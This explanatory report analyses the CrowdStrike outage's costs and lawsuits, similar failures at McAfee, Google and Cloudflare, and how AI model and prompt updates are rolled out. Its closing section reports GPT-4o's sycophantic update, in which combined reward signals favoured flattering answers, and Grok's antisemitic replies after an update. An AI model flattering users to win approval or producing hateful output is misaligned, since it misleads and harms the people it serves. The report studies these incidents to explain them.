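Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Large companies usually absorb the first part of a loss themselves, and their policies have low limits compared with what a long outage can cost. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion across the whole market. CIO Dive reported that the outage could be the worst single loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance. Even so, CyberCube told Fortune (2024) that it was far smaller than the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital.

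United Airlines was much better insured than Parametrix's average. It had agreed to bear the first $50 million of a loss and bought up to $200 million of insurance above that, in layers from different insurers. Each layer starts to pay when the ones below it run out. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United cancelled more than 1,600 flights and puts its covered loss at $113,670,277. If every insurer accepted the claim, insurance would pay about 56% of that loss.

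United says that seven insurers paid their full limits and that Homesite, which owed up to $5 million, refused to pay. On 20 July 2026 Homesite asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that it owed nothing, and United sued it the next day for breach of contract and bad faith.

A large part of the dispute concerns $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, cash payments and travel credits for stranded passengers. United says federal rules required these payments, so its policy covers them. Homesite says United described the travel certificates as "gestures of goodwill" and has not identified a law that required them.

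The passenger payments alone could decide the case. Homesite shares a layer of coverage that begins after the lower insurers have paid $45 million. United's loss was $63.7 million above its own $50 million share, enough to use up that layer. Without the passenger payments, the loss above United's share would be $43.2 million, too little to reach Homesite's layer.

*Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) describes two other objections. Homesite alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties and wrongly counted that money towards its own $50 million. It also disputes revenue that United claimed for later flights that ran on schedule. The outage was over for United by the morning of 22 July 2024, but the airline and its insurer were still arguing about what counted as a loss two years later.

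### Hospitals

The financial estimates do not measure the outage's effect on patient care. The best evidence on that comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025). The researchers, at the University of California San Diego, had data from before the outage because they were already scanning hospital networks over the internet for signs of ransomware attacks.

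The study covered American hospitals that use Epic, a common brand of electronic health record software. It used two kinds of scan:

- Every three hours, a program tried each hospital's public internet addresses and counted how many replied. The researchers recorded a disruption if the count differed from its level over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, a large departure from the usual variation.
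- Every two and a half hours, another program contacted the interfaces through which outside software exchanges data with the health records. A disruption meant that an interface did not answer.

Immediately after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) showed a disruption. The address scans alone found 460 of them, the record interfaces alone found 206, and both methods found 93. That is only slightly more than the 74 or so that both would have found by chance if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. The scans may have measured different systems from the interfaces, but some of the changes in the address counts could also have been ordinary faults that happened on the same day. The evidence from the record interfaces is clearer, because they averaged 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the outage and had 128 on 19 July.

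Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans identified, 321 were back to normal within six hours and 43 took more than 48 hours. (The study labels these counts "services", but its percentages fit the number of hospitals.) The median downtime for the record interfaces was 5.1 hours.

The researchers then visited the web addresses of 1,098 services that had stopped responding, read the code of their pages and searched for other clues to what each service did. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring, systems for viewing scans, and records from ambulance crews. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff schedules, and 58 supported research. The remaining services, more than half, were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages and test versions of software, or impossible to identify.

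The study cannot show whether the outage harmed patients, because it used no patient data. If a record interface did not respond, the record system was probably unavailable, but staff may have had another way to reach it. When such systems fail, hospitals switch to backup procedures, which earlier research has linked to more medical errors. To find out whether patients were harmed on 19 July, researchers would have to compare outcomes at affected and unaffected hospitals.

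The scans behind the 34% figure could not establish why a service had failed or whether the hospital used Falcon, and they could not reliably detect services behind firewalls or in the cloud. Since all the hospitals used Epic, the percentage may not apply to American hospitals in general.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It claims $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Stempel's Reuters report, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024.

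On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Ellerbe did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been negligent.

The most important surviving claim is gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. Ellerbe cited Delta's allegation that testing on one computer would have revealed the fault. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

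Delta can also pursue a claim of computer trespass. It says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no authority to install this one. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement gave it permission. Customers' version settings did not then cover Rapid Response Content, so the dispute may depend on which updates Delta had opted out of and what its contract allowed.

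Ellerbe narrowed a third claim, for fraud. Delta can still argue that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into its computers, but it cannot rely on statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims.

CrowdStrike's main defence on damages is that contract. It limits what either side can owe and excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said any liability would be in the "single-digit millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss. Delta's claim of gross negligence matters partly because courts are often less willing to enforce such limits when a company has been grossly negligent.

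CrowdStrike also blames Delta for its slow recovery. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say the airline had outdated IT systems and refused offers of help. The comparison with United gives this argument some support. Delta's net loss and United's covered loss both come to about $71,000 per cancelled flight, so Delta's outage was much more expensive because it cancelled more flights. If Delta had cancelled 1,600 flights, as United did, it would have lost roughly $114 million at the same loss per flight. More than three quarters of its claim therefore concerns the additional cancellations.

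This does not settle who was responsible for them. The two airlines have different networks and may have had different numbers of machines crash in important places. Delta's systems may also have been slow to recover, but they would not have needed to recover without the faulty update. A court could find that both Delta and CrowdStrike contributed to the loss.

When CrowdStrike published its annual report in March 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. It appears not to have gone to trial or been settled since. Discovery could produce the internal records missing from CrowdStrike's public account of how the fault got through, though the public may never see them if the companies settle.

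### Passengers and regulators

Passengers have had little success recovering money from CrowdStrike. Two groups sued in August 2024 for negligence and public nuisance. A federal judge in Texas, Robert Pitman, dismissed their combined case in June 2025, and their appeal was pending in March 2026. Passengers have a more direct claim against the airline that sold them a ticket. In May 2025 another federal judge ruled that Delta must face a proposed class action by travellers who said it had unlawfully refused them full refunds.

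The US Transportation Department also investigated Delta but closed the case in June 2026, as iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, have asked CrowdStrike for information about the outage and about how it reported revenue from certain customers.

### CrowdStrike's shareholders

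CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, a loss of $25 billion in market value. Shareholders sued, led by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees one of the country's largest public pension funds. They alleged that CrowdStrike had concealed poor testing from investors. Citing former employees, they said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and put "speed over everything else".

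Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he found two questionable statements about whether CrowdStrike met federal security requirements, but not enough evidence of intent to defraud. The shareholders chose not to amend their complaint and did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

The case did not resolve whether CrowdStrike's testing was adequate. A company can test its products badly without deceiving its investors, and the court dismissed the suit before either side had to prove anything about the testing.

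### What CrowdStrike lost

*Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report, lists outage expenses of $60.1 million for the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $117.7 million for the next, after subtracting expected insurance payments. CrowdStrike (2026) reported another $3.6 million for the six months to July 2026. In the last three months of that period, it recovered $14.5 million more than it spent. These expenses total about $181 million, less than two weeks of the company's current revenue. CrowdStrike also offered settlements to some customers, but said the amounts were immaterial and would be covered entirely by insurance.

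| Who lost money | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Parametrix's model |
| Cyber insurers | $400 million to $1.5 billion | CyberCube's early estimate |
| Delta | $500 million after fuel savings | Delta's own claim |
| United | $114 million | United's insurance claim |
| CrowdStrike | $181 million after insurance | CrowdStrike's accounts |

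These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Delta and United are in the Fortune 500, and insurers' payments cover part of their customers' losses. CrowdStrike's expenses were about 3% of what Parametrix estimates the Fortune 500 lost, and less than what Delta says it lost.

### Does a vendor have enough reason to slow down?

The gap between these losses gives a vendor less financial reason to release updates carefully. If one update in 40,000 causes such an outage, the Fortune 500's loss would justify spending up to $540 million a year on staged rollouts to prevent it, while CrowdStrike's own expenses would justify only about $18 million a year.

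This calculation probably understates what CrowdStrike had at stake. The expenses do not appear to include lost sales or the value of the "customer commitment packages" it offered after the outage, and they leave out the fall in its share price. Shareholders lost $25 billion on paper, more than four times the Fortune 500's estimated loss. An executive who expected a similar fall would have a strong reason to prevent another outage.

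The fall did not last. Judging by the size of the drop, CrowdStrike was worth roughly $78 billion before the outage, and 24/7 Wall St. put its value at about $235 billion in November 2026. *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the company had another record quarter and agreed that month to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares. Investors who sold in July 2024 lost money and missed these large gains. Other vendors could reasonably conclude that a company with a popular product can survive even an outage of this size.

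Insurance that customers buy does little to correct the problem. Insurers that expect more outages can charge an airline or a hospital more, but this pressures the vendor only if the customer then demands safer releases or a higher limit on the vendor's liability. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but small businesses usually have to accept the standard contract.

CrowdStrike evidently considered more than money. It introduced staged content releases within weeks of the outage, long before it knew how the lawsuits would end or whether its customers would stay. Its reputation and the attention of Congress probably mattered too. But these pressures came after the outage, when the danger was obvious. A court award could give vendors a stronger reason to act before an outage. If Delta recovered its full $500 million, CrowdStrike's cost would nearly quadruple before any further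 insurance payments, and other vendors could no longer assume that their contracts would protect them.

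## Has the same kind of failure happened before and since?

Similar failures have happened before and since July 2024. McAfee, another security company, disabled Windows machines with a faulty data update in 2010. Google and Cloudflare had outages in 2025 that resemble CrowdStrike's more closely. Both companies normally released new code in stages, but they sent some kinds of data to their whole networks almost at once, and the data triggered faults in the code.

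### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released virus definition file 5958. Virus definitions are data that describe known malicious programs, so they do much the same job as CrowdStrike's channel files. One of the new definitions also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file, on machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) that McAfee's software was treating a valid system file as malicious. Microsoft warned that once the software had quarantined the file, the machine would restart repeatedly and might show a blue screen.

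Security companies have good reason to watch svchost.exe. Many legitimate programs use it, and malicious programs often inject themselves into it (Krebs on Security, 2010).

Large organisations distributed McAfee's definitions through a central tool, ePolicy Orchestrator. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this tool seems to have spread the bad file faster, but administrators could not use it to repair the damage because the affected machines lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the file from its download servers for business customers, but this did not help machines that already had it. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* describes a repair tool for those machines that suppressed the false detection and then looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe on the machine's disk. Early estimates in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* started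 at 30,000 PCs, so the failure was probably far smaller than CrowdStrike's.

The cause was different too. McAfee's software read the file correctly and followed the definition in it, but the definition was wrong, so a bounds check or a memory-safe language would not have helped. Testing the update on one machine with the affected version of Windows would very probably have exposed the error, and a staged rollout would have limited the damage.

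### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a Google program called Service Control crashed worldwide. Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies, and Service Control checks the requests their software sends against policies, such as each customer's usage quota. Ventrata, a customer whose online orders and payments were failing, reproduced Google's own report on a status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

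Google had added code for extra quota checks to Service Control on 29 May. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part did not run during the rollout because it needed a particular kind of policy change to trigger it. At about 17:45 UTC on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database that Service Control reads, and the database copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, followed a null pointer and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

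As with CrowdStrike, Google's staged release of the code had not revealed the fault, because the data that would trigger it did not exist yet. Unlike CrowdStrike's, Google's bad pointer was null, so a null check could have prevented the crash.

Google responded quickly:

- Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10.
- They had built a "red button" that could switch off this part of the code. It was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40.
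- Smaller regions recovered first. One of the largest, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The large region was slow to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Programs usually avoid this by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay, so that they don't all retry at the same moment. Service Control did not do this. GitLab, which hosts software projects and depends on Google Cloud, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025).

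Google's public status page was down as well, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Ventrata started investigating at 18:27 UTC and traced the problem to Google by 18:45, an hour after the crashes began.

Google blamed missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with internal ones. Google wrote that it would have caught the problem in staging with a flag, but that depends on the timing. If the new code had still been on only for internal projects on 12 June, the blank fields would have done little harm. If Google had finished turning it on before anyone created a policy with blank fields, the flag would have helped no more than the region-by-region release did. Better error handling would have worked in either case.

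Google also promised to send out globally shared data in steps, with enough time to detect problems, even when the business wants it everywhere at once. It planned to make Service Control "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota, since at worst some customers use more than their share for a while, but it would be a poor choice for a check on who may read a file.

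### Cloudflare's limit check, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's inputs, which are called features. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their methods quickly.

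At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database used to produce the feature file, aiming to make database queries safer and more reliable. The program that builds the file queried the database for a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. Until then, the query had returned columns from only one database. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so the results contained duplicates and the file became much longer.

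The model normally used about 60 features. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, set aside memory for 200 and checked that a new file did not exceed this number. The new file did, and the proxy stopped with an error. Visitors to a large number of websites saw error pages instead. (Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the file had doubled in size, and elsewhere that the database's answer had more than doubled. Twice 60 is only 120, so something else must have pushed the count above 200, and the company did not explain what.)

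Unlike CrowdStrike's interpreter, Cloudflare's proxy had a limit check, and it never read or wrote beyond the space it had set aside. But when the check failed, its Rust code called `unwrap`, which stops the program if it finds an error instead of a value. The Windows graphics code that Check Point Research tested had also stopped when a check failed, so a program needs a safe way to continue as well as a limit check.

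Continuing to run after an error can also cause harm. Some customers were still on Cloudflare's older proxy, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many genuine visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing. A better fallback for both proxies would have been to reject the new file and keep using the previous one, though the scores would have been slightly out of date. CrowdStrike's sensor could have done something similar with a bad channel file and gone without one new detection.

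An automated test detected the failure at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but most traffic did not recover until 14:30 and the last services until 17:06. The diagnosis took so long partly because Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only if it happened to run on a part of the database that already had the change, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack to the engineers. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

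Cloudflare gradually rolled out the change that caused the outage, but this did not contain the damage because a single updated part of the database could produce a file for the entire network.

### A kill switch causes an outage, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, and needed the proxy to inspect larger requests. They increased the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and released this change gradually. An internal testing tool did not support the new limit. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

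To switch it off, staff applied a kill switch to a rule that ran a further set of test rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule of this kind. The older proxy skipped the rule correctly, then looked for its results, which did not exist. Cloudflare (2025) called this a straightforward error that had gone undetected for many years. The error affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of security rules, who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

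The kill switch's earlier successes, like CrowdStrike's four Template Instances with a wildcard in field 21, had not used the faulty code, so they could not have revealed the fault. The two Cloudflare outages also complicate the argument about programming languages. In November the new proxy, written in Rust, stopped while the old one kept running with wrong scores, but in December the old proxy failed and the Rust one was unaffected.

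The failure lasted 25 minutes. The setting reached all the servers in about a minute, and automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes after that. They reversed the setting at 09:11 UTC, which also took about a minute. A channel that spreads a mistake in seconds can spread the correction just as fast if it still works, which is a good reason to keep a fast channel for rollbacks even when new settings go out slowly. Returning to a recent version is usually safer than moving to a new state, because the servers have already run it. Cloudflare's kill switch, an emergency control like Google's red button, put the proxy in a state it had never been in before.

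The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* treated the outage as more proof that global configuration changes are dangerous. Cloudflare largely agreed. After the November outage, it had started planning to release configuration changes in stages, which it thought would have helped, but it had not finished that work.

### What did Cloudflare change?

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, compared the company's two ways of making changes. New software went first to employees' traffic, then to customers on the free service, then to a growing share of other customers, and the system automatically reversed a release if it detected trouble. Configuration changes went out all at once and reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. The company concluded that this speed was often useful but "rarely necessary", and planned to apply the software process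 to configuration as well by the end of March 2026.

The plan also dealt with the repair work. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so when the network failed, some staff could not reach the tools they needed to fix it. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down.

That work caused an outage at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it traffic for those addresses. Staff had been removing addresses by hand at customers' request, and engineers wrote a program to do this more safely. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The server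 treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, and the program began to delete them.

The program had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate it would have needed more than three hours to remove them all, so the damage was smaller than if the change had taken effect everywhere at once. The repair was slow because the program had also deleted settings, which Cloudflare had to rebuild. Staff restored the last blocks at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the withdrawals began. Tuber and Trumic put the total at six hours and seven minutes, which does not match their own timeline. Testing had again been incomplete. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow but not the program acting by itself, and their test data was not realistic enough to reveal the problem.

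Lorin Hochstein, who also raised questions about CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, noted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. This doesn't mean the programme was a mistake, but moving from manual work to automation is itself a large change, and the staged release system that might have caught the error was not yet in use for these addresses.

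Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had finished its fixes. A new component called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually while monitoring the network, and reverses them if something goes wrong. It can handle a data file like the one in November or a setting like the one in December. Servers that receive a file they cannot read now keep the last good one where possible. If there is none, they either let traffic through or block it, as the teams have decided for each case. Cloudflare's engineering rules now forbid `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI systems check code changes against the rules. On 7 April, more than 200 staff practised using emergency access in a drill.

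Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, but Cloudflare's announcement doesn't include a count of bad changes the new system has stopped, and Cloudflare says only that configuration goes out progressively "in most cases". Gradual rollout is also difficult for files that change as often as the bot detector's. If a rollout had four stages with an hour between them, Cloudflare would generate 36 new versions of the file before the first version reached everyone. Cloudflare would have to make the waits very short or skip most versions, and the fallback to the last good file would become more important.

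### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes them. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had delays in its banking services on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures on 17 November.

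The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Large organisations often have outages, and nobody quoted in the article said how many happen in an ordinary week, so it is unclear whether six was unusual.

AI did play an indirect part in one of them, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the resulting alert in October led organisations to install patches urgently. Clayton told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up after this patching. The agency said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two statements are compatible, but Clayton's is the only public evidence that AI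 was connected to the outage.

The NSA's failure is not a close match for CrowdStrike's, since the patches changed code and the trouble came when systems restarted, but it is relevant because the patching was rushed. Google reported the same month that attackers were using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If both are right, organisations will have to install more patches with less time to test each one.

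Microsoft's outage may be more like CrowdStrike's. The company traced it partly to a failure during a server upgrade and to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer. But it did not disclose what the fix was for, what triggered the defect or how fast the failure spread.

### How similar are the cases?

The table leaves out the November 2026 outages because too little detail about them is public. It also leaves out Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, which a new program caused minutes after its release.

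| Case | Latent defect | Triggering data | Speed of spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | None reported. The data itself was wrong. | A virus definition that matched a Windows file | No figure, but central update tools apparently made it faster | Repairs on each machine, many of them without a network connection |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The sensor supplied 20 inputs for 21 fields and did not check the list's length. | A pattern in field 21 | Every online Windows sensor could download it at once | Reversal after 78 minutes, then days of repairs, many by hand |
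| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New quota code did not handle a null pointer. | A policy with blank fields | Worldwide within seconds | Switched off within 40 minutes, but up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The proxy stopped if a file had more than 200 features. | A feature file with duplicate entries | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic, more than 5 for everything |
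| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The proxy looked for the results of a rule it had skipped. | A setting that switched off test rules | About one minute | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released code slowly and carefully but released data almost instantly. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released data quickly to keep up with attackers, and Google did so to apply the same quotas everywhere. After their outages, all three decided to release data in stages too. McAfee is a less certain match. An error message that DShield reproduced lists separate version numbers for the scanning program and the definitions, so McAfee did update them separately, but we can't tell from this whether it released the program in stages.

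The wait between groups has to be long enough for trouble to appear and be noticed before the next group receives the update. A short wait would probably have contained all three later failures. Google's engineers were at work within 2 minutes, and Cloudflare's monitoring detected both of its failures within about 3 minutes. Cloudflare took hours to find the cause of the November failure, but a company can halt a rollout without knowing why the first group failed.

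The recovery times differ much more than the speed of spread. Google and Cloudflare were repairing their own servers, which they could still reach with some difficulty. McAfee and CrowdStrike had disabled other people's computers and could not easily reach them. CrowdStrike's update was in circulation for less time than the bad files in Cloudflare's November outage, but CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover.

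### How common is this pattern?

We cannot answer that question from these cases, because they were chosen for their resemblance to the CrowdStrike outage. Anyone who looks for failures in which data triggered a hidden fault will find some, however rare they are. The selection excludes outages that began with a power cut, a broken cable or an ordinary bad software release. It also excludes the great majority of data updates, which caused no trouble. CrowdStrike alone had probably sent tens of thousands of these.

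The table also covers companies unevenly, with two of its five cases coming from Cloudflare. This may reflect how thoroughly Cloudflare reports its outages rather than unusually risky methods. Surfing Complexity considers its public incident reports the most detailed in the industry. A company that publishes only a sentence or two about each outage could have had the same failure many times without appearing in the table.

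A fair estimate would require counting every serious outage at a group of companies over several years, whatever the cause, and how many of them began with a change to data. It would also require the number of code and data releases in the same period. If a company makes a hundred data changes for every code release, data changes could cause most of its outages and still be individually safer than code releases. Companies have these records but rarely publish them.

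## Are updates to AI models and prompts released in the same way?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user without installing anything on their machines. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT in about a day, found that the new version flattered users, and withdrew it. Faulty central updates have also affected xAI's chatbot Grok and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. All three companies had testing procedures, but each missed a different problem.

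### What can a company change centrally?

The maker of an AI product can change four main parts of it:

- The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. New weights make a new model, even if the name stays the same.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product places before every conversation.
- Default settings control such things as how long the model reasons before it answers.
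- The surrounding code assembles the text that the model reads, stores the conversation and runs any tools.

New weights affect every product that uses that version of the model. A new system prompt affects every conversation in one product but not other products, even those that run the same model. A new default affects only users who have not chosen their own setting, though that is often most users. A code change affects everything that passes through that code.

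The system prompt is the closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's Rapid Response Content. It is text that can be edited without changing the model's weights or the program, but it has a large effect on what the product does.

Businesses that build products on a hosted model usually reach it through an API, an interface for programs, and name the model they want in each request. Providers redirect some of these names to newer models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists one, "chat-latest", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it four times between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other names for products in regular use. Pinned names always refer to the same release. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that every Claude model ID is pinned, although some older models also have short names that point to the latest dated version.

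In 2023, OpenAI said that it lets customers pin a model version because a new model may be better by most measures and still do worse at some tasks. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes this explanation and notes that the company also waits before pointing a general name to a new model, presumably so that early adopters can find any problems. This resembles CrowdStrike's N-1 setting for sensor code.

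Pinning, however, lasts only until the company retires the version. According to a notice that a customer quoted in *Clarification needed*, OpenAI will shut down several GPT-5 versions on 10 December 2026, including one dated August 2025. Google's *Model versions* says that a request for a retired model typically returns an error. Customers can at least test the replacement before the deadline.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with an image-encoding bug that made them worse at understanding pictures. Three days later it fixed both models under the same names, so customers who requested them by name got the bug and then the fix. OpenAI advised customers to rerun their tests.

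Pinning also does not protect a customer if the company withdraws the model. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's general release.

People who use ChatGPT have less control than API customers, because OpenAI decides when to replace the model behind it. Some API customers have also been unable to prevent changes to the model they use. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, researchers asked for a fixed, dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after they had published results. Another customer had found that only the version OpenAI keeps updating gave the output they wanted.

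If a developer publishes a model's weights as a file and a hospital runs the model on its own servers, the developer cannot change the hospital's copy, prompt or settings. A bad new version spreads only as fast as people install it. But the developer cannot repair or recall old copies, so a first version with a serious fault could remain in use for years.

### GPT-4o: a model that users liked too much

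On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the problem arose.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately, combined the good ones in a single model and then evaluated that model. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and each has a weight in the total score.

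The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them. Two signals determine each answer's score, and one of them, user feedback, starts with 20% of the weight. Three separate changes each add eight percentage points to that weight.

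| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total with no change (20%) | Total with one change (28%) | Total with all three (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The candid answer wins after any one of the three changes, but the flattering answer wins when all three are made together. Someone who tested each change separately would therefore approve all of them.

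OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, so interaction between the changes is only part of the explanation. Automated evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

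OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how groups respond to different versions. The test measured thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users liked the new model, but this was weak evidence because thumbs-up data had also helped train it. If people tend to reward flattery, the test would favour the model for a fault its training had encouraged. CrowdStrike's Content Validator had a similar weakness because it relied on the definitions file.

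Some OpenAI staff noticed a problem before the release, whereas nobody at CrowdStrike did, as far as outsiders know. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good test results than to these impressions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

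OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It watched early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous model. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

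Under the staging rule, a one-day release was too short to catch a fault that took about three days to recognise. But a longer wait would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion from the results.

OpenAI therefore mainly changed what it checks before a release. It said that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model early. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, which it had not done in April. It did not list a slower general release among the changes.

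### Grok: old instructions in a new prompt

Grok replies to users of the social network X who type "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

xAI published an explanation that weekend, and a Dutch page called *groks instructies* reproduces it in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that ran before the request reached the model. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what Grok read. xAI said this was independent of the model itself.

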